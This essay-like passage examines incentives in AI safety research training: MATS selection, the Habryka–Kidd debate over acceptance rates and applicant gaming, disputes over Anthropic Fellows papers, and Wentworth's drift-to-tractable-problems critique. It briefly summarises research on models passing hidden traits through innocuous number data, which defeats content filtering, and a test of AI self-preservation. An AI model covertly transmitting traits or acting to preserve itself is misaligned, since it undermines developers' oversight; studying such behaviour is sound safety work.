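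The mentor's own example of the alternative was a three-month internship with the researcher Owain Evans in 2017, spent sitting around and thinking about AI safety. It produced some blog posts but nothing particularly legible. The mentor thinks it led to deeper thinking later, but admits that credit is hard to assign. The example is also subject to survivorship bias, because people who spent three months thinking and then left the field don't usually write about it. The field was also much smaller in 2017, so an intern with a few blog posts faced less competition.

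For the next cohort, the mentor chose fellows who seemed happy to spend the whole programme thinking, without feeling much pressure to produce anything legible. There seems to be no public account of how they did. The closest evidence is Ngo's MATS page, *Richard Ngo*, where he offers fellows a lot of freedom as long as they aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting. One recent project treated a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly shared interests. Another used evolutionary models to describe circuits in neural networks. A third took results on programs that cooperate because of what they can prove about each other and extended them to uncertain cases.

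MATS does leave room for abstract work, since few people would choose these projects to impress a recruiter. But a mentor can relax the pressure to impress only after choosing the fellows. Ngo requires no specific qualifications, yet is excited by applicants who have written great blog posts or done creative projects. On a page for a different round, he described the work as mainly suitable for people with strong mathematics who had read some of his writing. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, the introduction to a podcast interview about MATS, describes some tangible research output as effectively a requirement. People who have spent their time only thinking may therefore never reach a mentor who would welcome that.

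One reply to the mentor's comment came from someone in roughly that position, with no PhD or coding skills and little background in AI. This person found it "incredibly difficult" to find mentors who would make room for thinking about intelligence, and was unsure about applying. Most mentors seemed to want fellows to test a specific hypothesis. If people like this don't apply, the work at a poster showcase will look more uniform than the interests of everyone who considered applying. Mentors may also have a good reason to avoid projects without a specific hypothesis, which are hard to supervise in an hour or two a week.

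Some MATS mentors offer fellows nearly the opposite of what Ngo does. In MATS's *Summer 2026* listing, a large group of mentors who share one application say that their fellows often continue after the programme, usually ending up with a first-author or joint first-author paper. They also say that people in the group often go on to organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI. Tracking Ngo's fellows and this group's would show how their careers differ but not why, because people who want papers will choose the mentors who offer them.

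### Speed, deadlines and posters

Fellows write more about speed than about shallowness. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a fellow from early 2026 recalls that the programme was "a lot about learning to go fast". The fellow had been running experiments overnight, using two graphics processors for eight hours, and switched to using 32 for half an hour. This took the same 16 processor-hours but gave an answer the same morning.

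Faster experiments don't necessarily make research careless, since they leave more time for checking, but they do favour questions that an experiment can answer. A researcher working out what it would mean for an AI system to have stable goals gains very little from 32 processors, and may envy colleagues who produce a new graph every half hour.

The effect of conference deadlines is better evidence that credentials influence what fellows do. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers the months after the main programme, when 36 fellows continued their projects. The NeurIPS deadline was 22 May, and the deadline for an interpretability workshop was a week later. According to the retrospective, such deadlines are important milestones for fellows and "shape their approach and focus". Fellows might abandon a question they can't turn into a paper by May, or they might just finish a paper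 sooner than they otherwise would have.

The poster session at the end of the main programme is also a deadline. MATS (2026) reports that all 87 fellows in the winter 2026 round contributed to it. A poster can present an unfinished idea well, but a fellow who knows from the start that a poster is due has a reason to pick an idea that will look good on it.

### What a falling acceptance rate shows

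The mentor's comment appeared under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by Ryan Kidd of MATS. Kidd argued that the field gives too much status to researchers and prolific writers and too little to people who start organisations. On this view, research credentials distort career choices as well as project choices, because someone who would have built a good organisation writes papers instead. Kidd, who founded an AI safety organisation, acknowledged a conflict of interest.

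Kidd also thought the field could grow quickly without losing quality, because funders and programmes like MATS could keep their standards high. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that they couldn't. He argued that rejected applicants feel they deserve a share of the field's resources, and that some will work to look like whatever the selectors want, which makes almost every way of judging talent less reliable. He compared the problem to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, or "lemons". Buyers then won't pay what a good car is worth, so the owners of good cars stop selling.

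Kidd answered that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years, and that rejected applicants put little pressure on MATS to lower it. This addresses only part of Habryka's objection, because applicants who have learned to imitate strong candidates can clear the bar without pressing MATS to lower it.

As evidence, Kidd pointed to the sharp fall in MATS's acceptance rate between summer 2022 and summer 2025. MATS had also become more selective about mentors, accepting all of them in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Habryka replied that a falling acceptance rate was the premise of his own argument, since more people competing for places means more people trying to game the selection.

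Neither side can infer much from the acceptance rate alone. Suppose a programme's screening passes 80% of able applicants. In its first year, the programme had 100 applicants and accepted everyone who passed. Now it has 1,000 applicants and accepts 50 at random from those who pass.

| Round | Able applicants | Share of less able applicants who pass | Acceptance rate | Share of fellows who are able |
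|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 of 100 | 10% | 31% | 77% |
| Now, same mix of applicants | 300 of 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 77% |
| Now, more weak applicants | 150 of 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 59% |
| Now, more weak applicants who imitate strong ones | 150 of 1,000 | 30% | 5% | 32% |

The acceptance rate is 5% in all three later cases, while the share of able fellows ranges from 77% down to 32%. Kidd's optimism makes more sense if MATS can rank the people who pass instead of picking among them at random. With ten times as many applicants, it could then take only the best. Whether quality rises depends on how well MATS ranks applicants, and on how much harder ranking becomes once they know the criteria.

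Kidd also said that mentors' ratings of fellows, job placements and coding scores had consistently increased, though he had no plots ready. The unsigned analysis of MATS's records only partly supports him. Average ratings hardly changed, while the share of fellows rated at least 8 out of 10 rose from 22% in summer 2024 to 33% in the next cohort, fell to 25% in summer 2025, and reached 40% in winter 2026, after the exchange. Kidd's claim therefore looks stronger now than it did at the time, but the ratings don't go back far enough to test it over all four years.

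Habryka instead attributed any increase to MATS taking on more mentors who mainly wanted machine learning skill and becoming good at finding people who had it. Kidd called this reading "basically correct". Mentors will give high ratings if they get the kind of fellow they want, whether that is a fast experimenter or an original thinker. Habryka asked whether MATS had ratings broken down by mentor. These would help because mentors who have supervised fellows since the early rounds may have kept roughly the same standards, though they can also change their minds about what they want.

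### Whether the field needs people who execute or people who set direction

By this point Habryka and Kidd agreed on much of what had happened at MATS. Habryka attributed it to the organisations that hire machine learning researchers, which have the most money and whose well-paid jobs attract the most applicants. He argued that a programme serving these organisations will come under pressure to produce people who carry out plans well, and will produce fewer who can decide what the plans should be. Kidd agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about research execution, but saw this as "a feature, not a bug".

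Kidd also accepted that the proportion of strong Connectors, the people who link theory to experiments, seemed to have fallen, but he thought their number had generally grown, because cohorts were larger and MATS considers research diversity when it selects mentors. If, hypothetically, Connectors went from 30% of 60 fellows to 20% of 120, their number would still rise from 18 to 24. Habryka doubted that the categories tracked anything important.

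The underlying disagreement is over whether the field lacks good ideas or people who can carry them out. In a later LessWrong discussion of MATS recruitment, one commenter argued that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can pursue, so the field needs people with the technical skill to execute them. Another replied that the field has few ideas likely to solve the alignment problem. A programme that favours execution is fixing a shortage if the first commenter is right, but if the second is right, it is adding staff to research that won't be enough however well they do it. Fellowship data can't settle this, because the answer depends on which research eventually proves useful.

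Ngo argues elsewhere that funders struggle to tell who will do good research, and to recognise good research even in hindsight. This is an argument against judging programmes by job placements, which are tempting to use because they are easy to count. Ngo makes that argument about student groups in effective altruism, a movement that has supplied many AI safety researchers, and worries that the movement will end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic. Critics face the same difficulty, since anyone who calls a poster shallow is judging the research without knowing what will come of it.

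Habryka's harshest claim was that by the end of the programme, half of MATS fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). Kidd said this was wrong in his experience, but he was willing to bet that the average fellow now spends much more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than fellows did three years earlier. MATS had often tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows had engaged with them.

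Neither of them had tested fellows. The closest thing to a measurement is an earlier set of ratings from winter 2023–24, in which MATS mentors gave the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk, and 85% of fellows at least 6. A 5 meant someone who might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. These ratings are reassuring about fellows' motives, but a committed person can still be vague about the arguments, and MATS has run several cohorts since.

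Even if Habryka is right about who gets in, he is mainly describing selection, not distortion. Suppose MATS accepts an engineer who loves running experiments and turns away a philosopher who would have questioned the whole research programme. That affects what research the field produces, even though neither applicant changed projects to please anyone. The remedies also differ. Giving credit for null results might persuade an ambitious fellow to take a risk, but to bring in the philosopher, MATS would have to choose different mentors or ask its mentors to choose fellows differently.

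Another commenter accused MATS of kicking out nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment. Kidd replied that the complaint referred to two people, and that MATS had decided with advice from a selection committee and feedback from past fellows. The commenter confirmed that these were the two people they meant, called their own criticism low-effort and praised MATS for engaging with it. They still thought that most of the field had its priorities wrong.

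Habryka doesn't object to public output as such. He thinks people should start organisations only if they have good strategic judgement, and that they should develop and demonstrate that judgement by writing and publishing, or at least learn from a mentor who has done so. That would make strategic essays a credential. If funders took the advice, some would-be founders would presumably learn to write essays that sounded strategic without having good judgement.

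### Simon Lermen's two cohorts

Simon Lermen took part in MATS in summer 2023 and summer 2025, so he could compare fellows from both ends of the period that Habryka and Kidd were arguing about. He guessed that their quality had gone down slightly. A few people in the earlier cohort had impressed him a great deal, and fewer did in the later one. But the earlier cohort also had more people he considered very incompetent.

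Lermen partly agreed with Habryka about understanding. He said some fellows in 2025 seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but he believed most were very concerned about it. In a poll he ran, a significant minority said they had preordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the subject. The poll is a rough measure of concern, since many people worry about AI without buying a book, and those who want to read the book may be more likely to respond.

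Lermen's comparison is useful because he saw both groups himself, but in 2023 he was two years less experienced and so perhaps easier to impress. He also knew only some of the fellows in each cohort, and people who work near each other tend to share interests.

A commenter suggested an explanation that would make everyone partly right. Early fellows had chosen a then-obscure field out of strong interest, and may have varied more in ability than later fellows, whom mentors chose for coding skill. In an invented example where ability is normally distributed, early fellows average 6.5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and later fellows average 7 with a standard deviation of 1. About 11% of the early fellows would score above 9, compared with 2% of the later ones. A group of 60 early fellows would therefore include about six outstanding people, and a group of 100 later fellows about two,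 even though the later group was better on average.

MATS's ratings weakly support this idea. The middle half of fellows' scores spanned 1.7 points in summer 2024 and 1.2 points in summer 2025, but the range widened to 1.5 points in winter 2026. There are no comparable figures for Lermen's first cohort.

Another commenter's explanation is that the first MATS cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years and had been waiting for something like it. Once they had been through the program, later cohorts were bound to include more newcomers. This could account for much of what Habryka noticed without any job-seeking or gaming, even if MATS had selected just as well every time.

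Lermen thought MATS should say more plainly that it exists because AI could kill everyone, which might put off people who mainly want its name on their CVs. He also proposed testing applicants on basic alignment questions without internet access or a language model, and wished for something like LessWrong votes but harder to game. Others objected that applicants could easily prepare for such questions, and that someone can build useful research tools without believing in existential risk. Habryka disputed the second point, arguing that people who don't care about the risk will follow money or curiosity, and that both are more likely to lead them to work on making AI more powerful.

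### The Anthropic Fellows papers

In August 2025, Evan Hubinger encouraged people to apply to Anthropic's fellowship, and a commenter replied that two papers from its last round didn't seem to be about safety. The dispute that followed is unusually specific because both sides discussed particular papers that anyone can read.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* found that models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason about it longer. The critic accepted that the paper included a test of whether models try to preserve themselves, but said most of the paper had nothing to do with safety. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced a way to train models without human-labelled answers. The critic thought this was among the most useful research topics for making AI more capable, and noted that the abstract mentions improving the training of leading models.

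Supporters of the second paper pointed to its results on truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness. The critic replied that the truthfulness benchmark mostly measures knowledge, because it tests whether models know the correct answer where people hold common misconceptions. The benchmark for helpfulness and harmlessness consisted almost entirely of innocent requests, such as designing a sudoku puzzle, so it gave models little opportunity to be harmful. Supporters also described the method as a step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people. But it works by making a model's answers consistent with one another, and a model with bad goals can also give consistent answers.

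One defender was comfortable with about one in six projects ending up outside safety and another one in six helping both safety and capabilities, because research often departs from its original plan and only some projects succeed. The defender also considered the inverse scaling work strongly related to safety, as part of a long-running effort that began at the nonprofit FAR AI. In the defender's view, fellows who spent months on it and found something interesting but unrelated to safety should not have to leave with nothing to show. Withholding the paper would also leave its safety findings unpublished.

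A fellow's career interests can affect a project when someone chooses the topic, when the fellow carries it out, or when the work is ready to publish. The defender makes a fair point about publication. It would be harsh to penalize a newcomer for an honest change of direction, especially if the paper does little harm. But accepting that point also means that fellows will tend to publish what they have, whether or not it still serves the purpose they came for.

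The choice of topic seems to have depended more on mentors. Another defender, who knew several of the people involved and thought both papers were good for safety, vouched for the supervisors but not the fellows. This defender conceded that a newcomer who wants a job may well go along with a senior mentor's project despite doubts about it. The critic didn't know how much choice fellows have, but wanted applicants to be told about the mix of projects in advance so that they wouldn't suddenly have to decide whether to refuse one.

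Habryka hadn't looked into the two papers, but he argued that readers should treat safety research from a leading AI company with some suspicion, because huge sums of money can bias people without their noticing. The defender replied that the supervisors had come to the company through the safety community and sincerely cared about the risks. Both were talking about the company's incentives. A fellow's hope of being hired by the same company would strengthen those incentives, but no one in the dispute gave evidence about what any fellow wanted to work on instead.

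Hubinger's example from the programme was *Subliminal Learning*. Researchers gave one model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to like owls, if both had started from the same underlying model. Developers therefore can't rely on filtering out text that mentions a bad trait to remove it. The result is surprising, easy to explain and plainly relevant to safety, so it would help anyone's job application. It is hard to see what a fellow with no interest in a career would have done better.

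So a legible project can also be important. But Hubinger picked this paper while recruiting, and the critic picked two papers to make a complaint. The first defender's fractions imply a total of six papers, which is too few to estimate how often projects stray from safety. Even if one paper in ten strayed over the long run, about 11% of six-paper rounds would include two or more that did.

### Whether employers see through it

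Marius Hobbhahn, whose accounts of hiring are among the most detailed, is less worried about applicants gaming the system, because he thinks interviews are hard to game and people who do something only for their CV tend to do it worse. If he is right, the pressure to seek credentials is partly self-correcting, since a candidate who picked a dull but impressive-looking project will have put less thought into it and will run out of things to say when the interviewer asks what surprised them.

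This is a good answer to the charge that applicants fake their skill, but a weaker one to the charge that they choose the wrong projects. The engineer who builds a benchmark because she wants the job may build it well and understand every part of it. An interviewer could question her for an hour and correctly conclude that she is capable, without learning that she had given up a better research question. Most people also have mixed motives, so the work may not suffer in the way Hobbhahn describes.

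Neel Nanda addresses project choice more directly. He advises newcomers to begin with short throwaway projects. Nobody will judge them on these, so they can follow a strange idea for a week and lose very little if it fails. They put their names to something only later, when they have a better sense of what is worth doing. This is sensible advice for anyone with the time, but a person with three months of savings may feel unable to use one of those months for work that no employer will see.

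Nanda also warns newcomers against following fads. His own specialism, interpretability, has been popular. A former MATS fellow recalls that between a third and a half of the projects in the winter 2023–24 round were on interpretability. MATS later moved away from that balance, for reasons the fellow didn't know. The fellow thought the field would be meaningfully worse off today if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into interpretability without the skills to judge how useful it was.

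Fads can arise without job-seeking, because newcomers read the same few exciting papers and most of them want to join in. Chasing a fad can also be a poor way to get hired, since later papers on a method attract less attention than early ones, and employers may have lost interest by the time they appear. A well-informed careerist would therefore avoid crowded topics for the same reasons as someone who cared only about impact. Newcomers are seldom that well informed, which is presumably why Nanda warns them.

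Legible work can also be worth doing for reasons unrelated to jobs. Three months of private thought help nobody else until the thinker writes something down, so that others can use the idea or find the mistake in it. Writing also often exposes gaps that had felt small to the author. A write-up that takes two weeks of a twelve-week fellowship uses a sixth of the time, which seems reasonable for most projects. Even the mentor who praised unhurried thinking wrote blog posts during that internship.

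Mentors can also push the other way. Alex Infanger, a fellow in the winter 2024–25 round, credits a mentor with encouraging "bold and ambitious research" and describes thinking much more about how research leads to impact. This testimonial appears on a website aimed partly at prospective fellows, so it is likely to be favourable, but it does show that someone who wants a career can also have an ambitious mentor.

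### John Wentworth on the drift towards tractable problems

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher and former MATS mentor, made a broader version of the complaint in December 2024. In an essay presented as a postmortem on the field, he argued that most alignment researchers had drifted away from the hard problems that matter most and towards problems they could make progress on. He compared them to someone who loses their keys in the dark but searches under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

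Wentworth argues that the field fills up over time with people who work on tractable problems, partly because of how careers work. These researchers get results, which bring them money, jobs and newcomers who follow their example, while people who work on the hard problems may have nothing to show for a year, and many leave. This would happen even if nobody ever chose a project with a job in mind.

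But he also thinks people avoid hard problems because working on them is unpleasant. Someone who has been stuck for months finds reasons to believe that an easier question is just as important. A researcher with a salary for life could do this as easily as a fellow looking for work.

The evidence from MATS fits both explanations. One commenter on Lermen's post counted about six mentors in an early round who worked on something like the basic principles of agency, meaning what it is for a system to have goals and act on them. The commenter counted only two in a recent group of five mentors under the heading "Agency", although the programme as a whole had grown. Mentors mostly have jobs or funding already, so newcomers' job worries can't have caused this shift directly. But some of these mentors may have got their own positions a few years earlier through work that was easy for employers to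 assess, so hiring could have had a delayed effect.

Funders might have had as much influence as employers. In another discussion, a commenter speculated that funders like evaluations, which test what models can do, because evaluations give them something concrete to show for their money. A grant for theory has a high chance of producing nothing tangible. A newcomer who lives on grants would feel pressure to produce something tangible even without applying for a job.

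Some of the drift may also be sensible. When Wentworth's kind of theoretical work began, researchers had no capable language models to experiment on. Now they do, so one would expect the field to run more experiments. Wentworth would answer that being able to run an experiment doesn't make it the right one. That is true, but it makes this a dispute about research priorities again.

If researchers choose easier questions mainly because they need a job, they should turn to harder ones once they have secure posts, as some professors seem to do after tenure. If they mostly flinch from hard questions, security should make little difference. Nobody has compared AI safety researchers' topics before and after they were hired, though their public papers and posts would make this possible.

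Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with more technical skill, roughly that of a physics postdoc. This fits his diagnosis, because a researcher who can't make progress on a hard problem will probably switch to an easier one whether or not employers will judge the work. If he is right, removing the pressure to publish would let many fellows attempt the hard problems, but only a few would keep working on them.
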